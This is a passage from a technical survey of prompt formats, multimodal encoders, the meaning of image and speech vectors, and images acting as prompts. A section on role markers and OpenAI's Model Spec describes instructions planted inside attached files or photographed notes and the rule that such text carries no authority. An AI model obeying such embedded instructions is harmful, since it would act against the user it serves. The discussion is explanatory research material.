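People can also write the task description as code. For *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions* (2023), Mayank Mishra and colleagues rewrote the English instructions for 132 tasks as short functions with names, comments and descriptions of inputs and outputs. They tested both versions on BLOOM and CodeGen models. Pseudo-code raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 7 to 16 points on classification tasks. The comments and the structure both contributed, so the gain came partly from a more explicit description rather than from the use of code. The models had not been trained for conversation, and CodeGen's specialisation in programming may have helped.

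In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (2024), Jia He and colleagues compared the same prompts in plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON, a notation that puts data into labelled fields. They report that GPT-3.5-turbo's performance on translating code varied by up to 40% with the format, and that GPT-4 was less affected by the format. No format was best throughout. A task description in code or JSON can clearly steer a model, but there is little reason to expect it to work better than clear prose in general.

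### Graphs and time series

A graph is a set of items and the links between them. A researcher can present one to a language model by writing out the links ("A is connected to B") or by training an encoder that turns the graph into a few input vectors. In *Let Your Graph Do the Talking* (2024), Bryan Perozzi and colleagues at Google trained such an encoder while keeping the language model's weights fixed. The encoder improved accuracy by up to 73 percentage points over written graphs on questions such as how many links a graph has or whether it contains a cycle. The comparison favours the encoder because it learned from training examples, while most of the text prompts involved no training.

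*OpenTSLM* (2025), by Patrick Langer and colleagues, makes a fairer comparison for time series because it also trained the models that received the numbers as text. When identifying sleep stages from recorded signals, models with a time-series encoder reached an F1 score of 69.9, compared with 9.05 for models trained on the written numbers. For recognising physical activities from motion sensors, the scores were 65.4 and 52.2. Long recordings are awkward as text because every measurement takes several tokens, and the model must recover the shape of a curve from a long list of digits.

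These results don't show that graphs and time series can act as prompts. A night's recording is content and the typed question is the prompt, even though the encoder's output has the same form as a soft prompt. Demonstrations that pair recordings with arbitrary labels would be a better test.

### Marking who is speaking

Chat systems use structure to separate instructions from different sources. A chat template is a small program that joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence. It puts a special token before each part to mark its role, and usually another after it. Users can't normally produce these tokens by typing, because the tokenizer reserves them and splits typed copies into ordinary tokens.

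The model processes the markers like any other tokens. During training on conversations, it learns to reply after the assistant's marker and to treat text after the system marker as standing instructions. But the word "translate" enters the model as the same vector whether it appears in a system prompt or a quoted letter, a problem *ASIDE* tries to solve.

Role markers also don't separate the parts of a single message. If a user pastes in a letter and asks for a summary, the letter and the user's request are both in the user's turn. Quotation marks, headings or JSON fields can show where the letter begins and ends, but they are ordinary tokens, and the model has to infer from them that a request in the letter was meant for someone else.

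OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers such cases. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict, and that each instruction has a level of authority that helps to resolve the conflict. The first version, from 2024, gave no authority of their own to instructions inside quoted text, attached files, tool outputs or "multimodal data", which includes images and audio. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that models were to treat such instructions as information.

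OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version updates the rules on authority and adds a subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new and previous texts "philosophically and practically similar", so the default for instructions inside data probably still applies.

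Under that default, the model can still use context as evidence. If a user attaches a report in British spelling and asks for another paragraph, the model can reasonably infer that the new paragraph should use British spelling too. If the report also contains an instruction for every reader to reply in French, the model shouldn't follow it, because the user hasn't asked for French. The user can give that instruction authority by typing "follow the instructions in the file", and the same applies to instructions in a photographed note. OpenAI intends its models to behave this way, but they don't always do so. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

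The 2024 rule is harder to apply to speech. When someone talks to a model instead of typing, the recording is both multimodal data and the user's request, so a literal reading of the rule would leave the user with no authority. The system has to distinguish the user's voice from a radio in the background, and a chat template that marks the whole recording as the user's turn doesn't help the system make that distinction.

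## How images and sound are turned into input a language model can use

Soft prompts show that a language model can process input vectors that match no word. A developer can therefore give a language model a photo or a recording by converting it into vectors of the right length or into new entries in the model's vocabulary.

### Three designs and a detour through text

Suppose a user sends a square photo, 672 pixels on a side, with a typed question about it. The most common design passes the photo through an *encoder*, a separate network trained on images, and then through a small *projector*. *GroundAnything* (2026) gives the dimensions for a model that joins the image encoder of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to the architecture of Qwen3-4B:

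1. The system cuts the photo into 48 rows of 48 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which makes 2,304 patches.
2. The encoder, a 27-layer transformer, computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for every patch. Patches attend to each other, so the vector for a patch of brown fur can reflect the rest of the horse.
3. The projector joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches into one vector of 4,096 numbers, which leaves 576 vectors.
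4. Two linear layers, with a nonlinear step between them, turn each of these into 2,560 numbers, the length of a word vector in this model.

With $v_i$ for the joined encoder vectors and $e_j$ for the word vectors of the question, the language model receives

$$[\,\mathrm{proj}(v_1),\ \dots,\ \mathrm{proj}(v_{576}),\ e_1,\ \dots,\ e_n\,]$$

The projector can be even simpler. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes one with only a linear layer.

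Sound works in much the same way, except that the encoder's input is the strength of different frequencies over time. The audio encoder described in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) produces 12.5 vectors per second, or 375 for a 30-second clip. Rates vary a lot between models. Figures in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues, 2025) work out to 750 vectors for the same clip in Qwen2-Audio but only 88 in SALMONN, where each vector covers about a third of a second.

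A different design turns the input into *discrete codes*. An encoder again computes a vector $z_i$ for each patch or moment, but the system then keeps only the number of the nearest vector $b_k$ in a fixed codebook:

$$c_i = \arg\min_k \lVert z_i - b_k \rVert$$

The developer adds these numbers to the vocabulary, and the model learns a vector for each, as it does for words. It can then also produce images or speech by predicting codes. But the model can't tell apart two sounds that have the same code. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) distinguishes semantic codes, which mostly capture what someone says, from acoustic codes, which keep more of how it sounds.

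The third design has no separate encoder. According to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B Unified makes one token from every block of 48 by 48 pixels, which contains 6,912 colour values. The paper's own version uses smaller blocks, and a single linear layer between two normalising steps turns each block's raw values into an input vector. No other network processes the image first, so the language model's own layers must learn to recognise shapes and objects through joint training on images and text.

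The table compares token counts, assuming the system doesn't resize the photo. The figures for discrete image codes, the caption and the transcript are only illustrative.

| Route | Photo, 672 × 672 pixels | Speech, 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projector | 576 (Kimi K3's encoder) | 88 (SALMONN) to 750 (Qwen2-Audio) |
| Discrete codes | 1,764 (one per 16-pixel patch) | 1,200 (40 per second) |
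| Raw patches | 196 (Gemma 4 12B Unified) | – |
| Caption or transcript | about 20 | about 100 |

Captioning or transcribing first can be attractive, as the last row shows, because the language model needs no changes and the input is short. But the model receives only text, so anything the caption or transcript leaves out is lost before the model reads the question. A transcript of the angry call about a late parcel would contain the complaint but not the tone.

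Liu, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023), in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words*, compared image vectors with captions as input to a small GPT-2 model that planned simulated household tasks. With training that updated the language model's weights, the success rate on familiar kinds of task was 55.3% with image vectors and 53.2% with captions. On unfamiliar kinds, it was 27.8% with image vectors and 20.3% with captions. When the model's weights stayed fixed, the rates with image vectors were only 48.0% on familiar kinds and 16.5% on unfamiliar ones, lower than those for captions with a trained model. The image vectors may have kept more of the picture than the captions did, but the model needed training to use that information.

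Kimi K3 has an image encoder. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes separate encoders for images and sound, and the sound encoder produces only 6.25 vectors per second. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses continuous vectors to understand images and discrete codes to generate them. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes a series of models without a separate encoder, from Fuyu and EVE to its own NEO-ov, which also handles video. These published designs don't show how closed models such as GPT-5, whose basic architecture was undisclosed as of 2025, take in images.

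### Steering a model whose weights never change

Most current systems train several of their parts on images, which makes it hard to tell what the language model could already do. An early system called Frozen separated the two. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on text. They never changed its weights. They trained an image encoder from scratch to turn each picture $x$ into just two input vectors, $v_\phi(x)$, that would make the model produce the picture's caption $y$:

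$$\max_\phi \sum_l \log p_\theta\big(y_l \mid v_\phi(x),\ y_{1:l-1}\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's fixed weights and $\phi$ for the encoder's weights. Training works as it does for a soft prompt, except that it adjusts the encoder, which computes new vectors for each picture.

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues then asked the model questions about pictures, a task it was not trained on. The table shows accuracy in percent with no examples and with four examples in the prompt.

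| Version | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5 | 38.2 |
| Language model also trained on captions | 24.0 | 29.2 |
| Encoder trained and tested on blacked-out pictures | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| Whole system trained from scratch | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training the language model on captions made it worse at answering questions, probably because there were far fewer captions than pages of ordinary text. Frozen also kept knowledge from its text training. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, Frozen could name the Wright brothers, even though the captions in its training data used general words in place of people's names. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues selected that answer from about five attempts, so it doesn't show how Frozen usually performed.

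When every picture is blacked out, the encoder can learn only one fixed pair of vectors, which is an ordinary soft prompt. That prompt alone scored 26.2% without examples, and seeing the pictures added only 3.3 points. With four examples, seeing them added 4.9 points. Much of the vectors' effect was to get the model to answer in a suitable way. Frozen could also caption a picture without any instruction, because its encoder had learned to produce vectors that lead to captions. In that sense, the encoder supplied a prompt along with the picture's content.

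Frozen's encoder was trained entirely on the language model's errors, so it could have adapted its output to suit the model. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) allowed much less adaptation in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. Their system, LiMBeR, kept both the image encoder and the 6-billion-parameter language model GPT-J fixed. They trained only a linear map between the two, again on captions, and put the text "A picture of" after each image.

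Merullo and colleagues compared image encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, an NF-ResNet to sort images into named classes, and BEIT to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without any words. The captions generated for animal pictures named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with the NF-ResNet, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with an untrained encoder. On a standard captioning score, the CLIP version reached 54.9, better than the 47.5 of a comparable system in which the encoder and parts of the language model were also trained.

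When captions based on BEIT's vectors named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as in the other encoders' mistakes. The vectors seem to have conveyed that an animal was small and furry, but not whether it was a squirrel or a rabbit. After BEIT was trained to classify images, its captioning score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. The original BEIT vectors could also make answers worse. With four examples, the system using them answered 31.7% of questions about pictures correctly, while GPT-J scored 37.0% without seeing the pictures.

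In both systems, only the input vectors differed between a run on a picture of a horse and a run on a picture of a bus, so they must have caused the difference in the captions. This shows that vectors not derived from text can steer a model trained only on text. LiMBeR also shows that the map can be as simple as a linear one, which can rotate, stretch or discard directions but can't create a distinction that the encoder has not already made. The untrained encoder's failure confirms that the map did not do the recognising. Training the map determined which direction in the encoder's output should go to which direction in the language model's input. Without such a map, a text model could not use the encoder's vectors.

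### What image vectors mean to the model

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the map in the BEIT version of LiMBeR turns a patch of horse into something close to the vector for "horse". For each projected image vector, the researchers found the five nearest words in GPT-J's vocabulary and measured how well those words fitted the picture. On average, they fitted no better than the words nearest to random vectors, with scores of 19.17 and 19.22 respectively.

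The translation seemed to happen deeper in the network. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for units in GPT-J's feed-forward layers that responded to a picture and raised the probability of a word in its caption. One unit in layer 14 responded to horses and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the highest-scoring units were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. Ablating 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of all feed-forward units, lowered the probability of the caption's main noun by 80% on average, while ablating the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. GPT-J was trained only on text, so these units must have formed during that training.

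This became a common picture of how vision-language models work, but it rested on one model, whose encoder had never learned from words. It also relied on finding the nearest words in the vocabulary, which Khashabi and colleagues had already shown can be misleading for soft prompts. For images, this method might also miss closer matches, because a vector that already reflects a whole scene might be more similar to the activation of a word the model has read in context than to a word's fixed vocabulary vector.

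In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a test on that idea. They ran about three million captions through a language model and stored the activations of the captions' words at several layers. For any image token, they then looked for the most similar stored activations, from any layer. For instance, a patch of a clock tower matched "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". They used GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the five best matches fitted the picture, and its judgments agreed substantially with people's.

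Across 15 vision-language models with language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, 68% of image tokens were interpretable by this method, averaged over layers, compared with 32% using nearest vocabulary words and 24% using the logit lens. The criterion was generous, since a match could refer to something elsewhere in the image, but it was the same for all three methods. In nine models for which Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector, most image tokens were already interpretable at the input, even when the image encoder had been trained without any text. In some of these models, even the nearest vocabulary words fitted more than half of the image tokens, so Schwettmann and colleagues' negative result doesn't hold in general.

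Image vectors at the input unexpectedly resembled text activations from deeper layers, mostly layer 8 in one model and layer 16 in another. Krojer and colleagues call this the mid-layer leap. Because layers only add to the residual stream, an image vector can start out in a form that middle layers use and pass through the early layers with little change. Consistent with this, Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens changed very little from layer to layer.

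Their method has its own weakness, which they reported in a November 2026 update. In three models, a few stored activations were the nearest match for most image tokens, whatever the picture showed, which made interpretability seem to fall sharply at some layers. After they rescaled each dimension, 50 to 80% of the tokens were interpretable at every layer. More importantly, they didn't test whether the model's answers depend on the meanings they found.

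In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40% of image tokens in models from the LLaVA, Qwen-VL and InternVL families were nearly the same for every picture. Removing these tokens did not lower performance. The other 60% carried information about objects, colours and written words before the language model had processed them. The researchers also made image tokens skip the attention and feed-forward steps that normally update them, so that text tokens received them more or less unchanged. This hardly affected performance on most standard tasks, but lowered it on a few that depended heavily on vision. They too found that the image vectors fit the middle layers best, and that inserting them there directly was enough.

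In these newer models, the translation that Schwettmann and colleagues located inside the network therefore seems to be at least partly complete at the input, though middle layers may still be needed to turn the result into words. Neither of the 2026 studies repeated the test on GPT-J with BEIT, where the language model may have done more of the translation.

### What speech vectors mean to the model

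Speech has an obvious text equivalent, so its vectors might match words more closely. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues looked up the nearest vocabulary entry for each projected speech vector in three models and compared it with the spoken word. In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, many matches were English translations or related words, even for languages SALMONN's developers had not trained it on. In a French sentence about someone's death, "mort" matched "died", and "mardi" (Tuesday) matched "Sunday". In Phi-4-Multimodal, the matches more often sounded like the spoken word. For example, the French "mari" (husband) matched the fragments "aris" and "ari".

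A likely reason is that Phi-4's encoder learned only to transcribe speech, whereas SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use the encoder from Whisper, which OpenAI trained both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English. The models also differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis. At most half of the spoken words had a recognisable match, even though a word counted as a phonetic match if just over half of its sounds appeared in the right order.

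*Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared whole sets of vectors instead of single matches. It used CKA to measure how similar speech vectors were to the transcript's word vectors at the language model's input. In four existing models, the similarity was only 0.36 to 0.43. Training that rewarded a closer match raised it to 0.64 and gave good results on several benchmarks, but another version reached 0.71 and did worse on the main tests of chat and reasoning. Speech vectors don't have to resemble word vectors at the input to be useful, which would be expected if they, like image vectors, are already partly in a form that word vectors take on later in the model.

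A spoken word may become easier to read from a model's activations after the first few layers. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models of up to a few billion parameters that receive speech as discrete codes and continue it by generating more codes. The training sequences switched between text and speech in mid-sentence but never required the model to transcribe speech. In a model based on Llama-3.2-3B, the logit lens gave mostly speech codes up to layer 2, mostly text from there to layer 25, and speech codes again in the last layers.

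In those middle layers, the word being spoken could often be read from the activations. For 62% of words, the correct word was among the ten most probable tokens at some layer and some point in the word. When a spoken prompt asked about the capital of the United Kingdom, "London" also became readable, although nobody had said it. Words became readable gradually as they were spoken, so "kingdom" first appeared as "king" and "Pakistan" as "pack".

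This effect depended on training. In models that Sternberg and colleagues trained for comparison, the figure was 49% when they started from a text model and one third of the training data mixed speech with text. Without mixed sequences it was 4%, and with mixed sequences but no earlier text training it was 2%. They used only the logit lens for this comparison, so the models with low figures may have stored the words in a form that it can't detect. They also didn't test whether changing the hidden text would change the continuation, so a model could represent "London" as text in layer 20 without using it to choose its next speech codes.

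Sounds other than speech can also become readable as words inside a model. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) studied a model that takes video with sound and found tokens for sources such as a horse, a keyboard or a door. These tokens were often in Chinese, a language well represented in the base model's training. When the sound did not match the picture, 61% of the sound's content was readable inside the model, but only 23% appeared in its captions.

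Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, traced audio information to the last layer of a language model. They connected five audio encoders in turn to Qwen3.5-4B and trained the system to transcribe speech, recognise emotions and describe sounds. On a task using recordings of single musical notes, a linear probe on Whisper's output was correct up to 97% of the time, while the complete model chose the right option only 14% of the time. Probes could still recover the information at the last layer, so it had not been lost on the way.

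Jo and colleagues then retrained only the rows of the output matrix that score the answer letters, and accuracy rose by 30 to 42 points on average over six tasks. They conclude that the model had the information but failed to turn it into the right answer. This experiment is not fully independent of the probes, because fitting those rows to labelled examples amounts to training another linear classifier on the last layer. It confirms that the letters were poorly connected to the sounds, but it can't show whether the rest of the model would use the same information when a sound is supposed to change how it replies.

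## Images as prompts

A model's activations can contain information about a picture that doesn't affect the reply, so researchers have to look for changes in behaviour to find out whether images can act as prompts. A picture could cause such changes in four ways. It can contain a *written instruction*, like the photographed note that asks for an answer in French. It can be paired with a label as part of a *demonstration*. A *mark* drawn on it, such as an arrow, can direct a question to one part of the scene. Its *content* can also shift the tone or topic of a reply, even if nobody asked for that.

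### Written instructions

The simplest experiment is to move a typed question into the picture. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) added a white strip below each photo and printed a question on it, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They tested several combinations of printed and typed text on 1,000 such questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
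|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | 80.2 | 74.4 | 84.0 |
| Typed question, blank strip in the picture | 80.5 | 75.0 | 84.0 |
| Same question typed and printed | 83.0 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| Printed question, typed request to answer it | 82.1 | 54.0 | 55.0 |
| Printed question only | 84.3 | – | – |

Qwen answered questions printed in images without any typed message, and slightly more accurately than it answered typed questions. LLaVA and InstructBLIP tended to describe the picture instead, as if the question were part of the scene, until the researchers typed "Answer the questions in the image". Even then, both models answered "yes" 99% of the time, so their accuracy was little better than guessing. Describing the question would not obviously be a mistake under OpenAI's default rule, by which text inside images has no authority of its own.

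The third row suggests that failing to recognise the instruction was only part of the problem. There, LLaVA also received the full question as typed text, yet adding the printed copy lowered its score by 20 points, while adding a blank strip did not lower it. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the image encoder, CLIP, whose last layer concentrates its attention on the patches that contain text. A related possibility is that the model takes the printed word "chair" as a sign of a chair in the picture, in which case the question may be acting as content. Printing an unrelated question in the strip would test this.

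Qwen's gain also has two possible explanations. The reported scores imply that about half the questions had the answer "yes", and that printing the question in the picture led Qwen to find about five more objects per 100 questions and make about one more false claim. Wang and colleagues attribute this to better visual understanding. With typed questions, however, Qwen missed more than a third of the objects that were there and almost never invented one, so a greater readiness to say "yes" could also explain the gain. Their test with captions favours the first explanation. When they printed the request for a description in the picture, the share of captions that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 32.3% to 24.7%, which a greater readiness to say "yes" would not explain.

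Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, ran a broader comparison, with seven models, seven benchmarks and five input modes. In the first mode, the model received everything as text. In the second, an image contained everything, including the instruction. The third combined a typed instruction with an image of the problem. In the last two, the model had to transcribe the image, and then either solved the problem in the same reply or received its own transcript as a fresh text prompt. These are the accuracies, in percent, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

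| Model | Text | Image | Typed instruction and image | Transcribe and solve together | Transcribe, then solve from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
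| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B did much worse when everything moved into the image. Both recovered completely when they transcribed the image first and then worked from the transcript, which shows they could read the problem. The difference was in how they replied. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters for a text problem and 32 for an image, enough for an answer but not for any working. Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors from text and 16.7% of errors from images, while the share of errors in factual knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

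They conclude that image input suppresses step-by-step reasoning, but the table suggests more broadly that whether these models write out their working depends on fairly small changes in how a task is presented, including putting it in an image. Pixtral-12B solved 3.8% of the problems from ordinary text and 75.9% when it had to transcribe an image first. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored about 95% both when everything was typed and when everything was in the image, but 4.5% when the instruction was typed and the problem was in the image. In that sense, the medium can steer a model by changing how it replies to the same words.

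Changing the font of the text also shifted accuracy by up to 38 percentage points, and a handwriting font lowered it the most. Misreading doesn't explain this well, because in a separate test two of the models got only 0.9 to 6.1% of the words wrong when transcribing the handwriting. Most models kept their accuracy at half the resolution and declined sharply below that, but InternVL3.5-8B was unaffected.

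Black text on a white canvas is also an unusual kind of picture. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 scored 51.9% from text and 77.3% from images of the original pages. Sun and colleagues think this is because models see many real documents in training. But the images showed only the relevant pages, so if the text version contained the whole paper, the answer was also easier to find in the images. On questions about Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.2 scored 97.5% from text and 94.0% from screenshots.

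The best evidence for their diagnosis comes from retraining. They collected a model's own correct solutions to typed problems, paired each with an image of the same problem, and trained the model to produce that solution from the image. Training only the language model, with the image encoder unchanged, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images from 30.7% to 92.7%, so the encoder must already have been supplying enough information. Including solutions with wrong answers in the training set made little difference, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write out its steps. Training only the encoder still raised accuracy to 85.3%, so changing the image vectors can also be enough to bring back the longer replies.

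### What visual training does to instructions

Training on images can also make a model worse at following text instructions. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, built LLaVA-style models from Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and gave them text tasks with rules such as "output 'foo' if the review is positive". After training on a standard set of 150,000 conversations about images, the models followed such rules less well than the language models they were built from.

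The decline in rule-following came from a lack of training examples with instructions about the form of the answer, not from the images. Shiono and colleagues made small training sets with and without images, and with and without these format instructions. Models trained without the instructions followed rules less well than models trained with them, even when the training used only text. Adding 5,000 examples with format instructions (about 3% of the total) to the standard set restored much of the lost ability.

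Part of the loss comes from extra words, which the score penalises. If the required answer is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive", it gets 0.4 out of 1. In the Llama 3.1 version, the added examples hardly changed how often the correct label appeared somewhere in the reply (66.9% before and 67.4% after), so they mostly improved the form of the replies. In the Llama 2 version, that figure rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model also seems to have got better at applying the rule.

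### Pictures in place of words

An image of a sentence tests whether a model can read. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) instead replaced individual words with pictures of the things they name. In a question about drawing aces from a pack of cards, for example, photo-like images replace the words "cards" and "aces", and the rest of the sentence remains text. They converted 1,516 multiple-choice questions this way, using an average of four or five pictures per question, and tested 42 models.

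Every model did worse with pictures. The modality gap ranged from 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points and averaged 19.6. Among the stronger models, GPT-5.2 fell from 97.2% to 88.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 97.6% to 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 98.4% to 92.6%.

Two controls help explain the drop. In one, Hua and colleagues restored the words and added blank white pictures of the same size, to test whether the longer input caused the drop. In the other, each picture showed the printed word it replaced.

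| Model | Text | Text and blank pictures | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Blank pictures did not reduce performance. Pictures of words reduced it very little in the better models, so most of their loss came from having to recognise what a picture stood for. LLaVA-OV-7B lost almost as much from pictures of words as from pictures of things, and apparently could not use images in the middle of a sentence at all.

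Some of the remaining gap for the best models may come from the test itself. Two people who chose the intended word for each picture from four options were right for 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. The unclear pictures were concentrated in specialist subjects such as virology, but if about one picture in ten were unclear and these were spread evenly, more than a third of the questions would contain at least one. Hua and colleagues also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide which questions to keep. When they rebuilt part of the selection with GPT-5-mini, the gap for Gemini 3 Flash grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points but nine models kept the same ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact size of the small gaps.

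Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to think step by step raised their scores on both versions but did not reliably narrow the gap. Training on examples with pictures in place of some words did narrow it. Qwen2-VL-7B had a gap of 26.8 points after extra training on text, and 16.7 after training on the same examples with pictures swapped in.

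Most of these pictures are content under the substitution test, because the typed words around them still set the task. Wordless assembly manuals are closer to visual instructions. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment*, used the manuals for 29 IKEA products to test two Gemini models and 17 open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Written descriptions of the diagrams raised the open models' accuracy at putting three steps in order by 23.6 points, but lowered accuracy at matching a video clip to the right diagram by 3.1 points.

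Liu and colleagues infer that text draws the models away from the visual evidence. The first result is at least as informative, because the tested models could use an instruction once it was in words but often could not get it from the drawing. Claude Opus 4.6 had already done much of the interpretation by writing the descriptions, which included the state of the furniture after each step. The tested models only had to understand the manual, and a model that has to act on a diagram could face further difficulties.

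The leading models of late 2026 are far better at all of this, but they still make most of their elementary mistakes in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with images. The questions come in groups of four variants, and the strictest score counts a group only if the model answers every variant correctly on all four tries. On this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 90.2% on vision. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% and 69.9%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% and 62.4%.

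Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72% to perception. The share depends on the mix of questions, and Kelly and colleagues used questions that some model had already got wrong. But *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which analysed 8,573 failures by 24 models on different visual tasks, also attributes most failures to perception (53%) and only 5% to reasoning. Most of the remaining failures involved inferring something that the picture did not show.

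More reasoning helps little with such errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical questions but only 3.1 points on vision. Sun and colleagues found that a lack of reasoning was the main problem, but the two results are compatible because printed arithmetic is easy to see and takes several steps to solve. Counting the steaming mugs in a photo takes hardly any steps and depends on seeing them correctly. A model could fail to follow an instruction in an image either because it misperceives the image or because it reasons too little.

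### Demonstrations with pictures

A model can infer its task from labelled pictures without being told what the task is. If the accompanying text could also have revealed the task, the model's success does not show that the pictures steered it.

Early results did not meet this condition. With the Frozen system, four examples helped nearly as much when every picture was black, so most of the benefit must have come from their text. VL-ICL Bench, introduced by Zong and colleagues in 2024, therefore includes tasks that depend on the pictures. In its operator induction task, each example picture shows two numbers and the label gives a result, so the model has to work out the operation that connects them.

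Later studies also found that models used the text more than the pictures. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) tested seven models with example images and captions. The models attended mainly to the text of the examples and made little use of the images. Instruction tuning improved their response to instructions and could make them rely less on the examples. The example images add little in captioning, because the captions alone show the desired length and style.

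*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) says it is contested whether these models genuinely learn from the images in their examples. It points out that even when a test flips the labels, a model can learn to reverse its answers from the text of the examples alone.

The most direct evidence comes from Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Watch and Learn*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same two tasks in four forms:

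| Form of the demonstrations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 99.8 |
| Pictures, which the model first transcribes | about 100 |
| Pictures, with a question that describes the task | 78.3 |
| Pictures, with a general instruction to follow the examples | 44.8 |

The model could identify what was in the pictures and learn the rule from text, but it had trouble doing both at once. A typed hint about the task made up for much of this difficulty. Shabtay and colleagues conclude that the model relies on textual shortcuts and underuses the pictures.

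Their shuffling experiment shows that the pictures still matter a great deal. Over five tasks with the general instruction, the untrained model reached 66.6% accuracy with four demonstrations. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the pictures, accuracy fell to 35.7%, close to the 32.4% it reached with no demonstrations. Since shuffling changes only which label goes with which picture, nearly all of the benefit came from the pairing. Demonstrations of a different rule lowered accuracy to 16.4%, well below the score without any, as one would expect if the model picked up the wrong rule from them. Qwen3-VL-8B does learn from visual demonstrations, but much less reliably than from text.

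This weakness seems to come largely from training. Shabtay and colleagues built 23,578 training examples in which no text states the rule, so a model can find it only by comparing the pictures and their labels. In a variant, they also hid half of the labels at random, so the demonstrations without labels gave the model only a picture. The table shows accuracy on the five tasks, averaged over prompts with one, two and four demonstrations.

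| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 75.7 |
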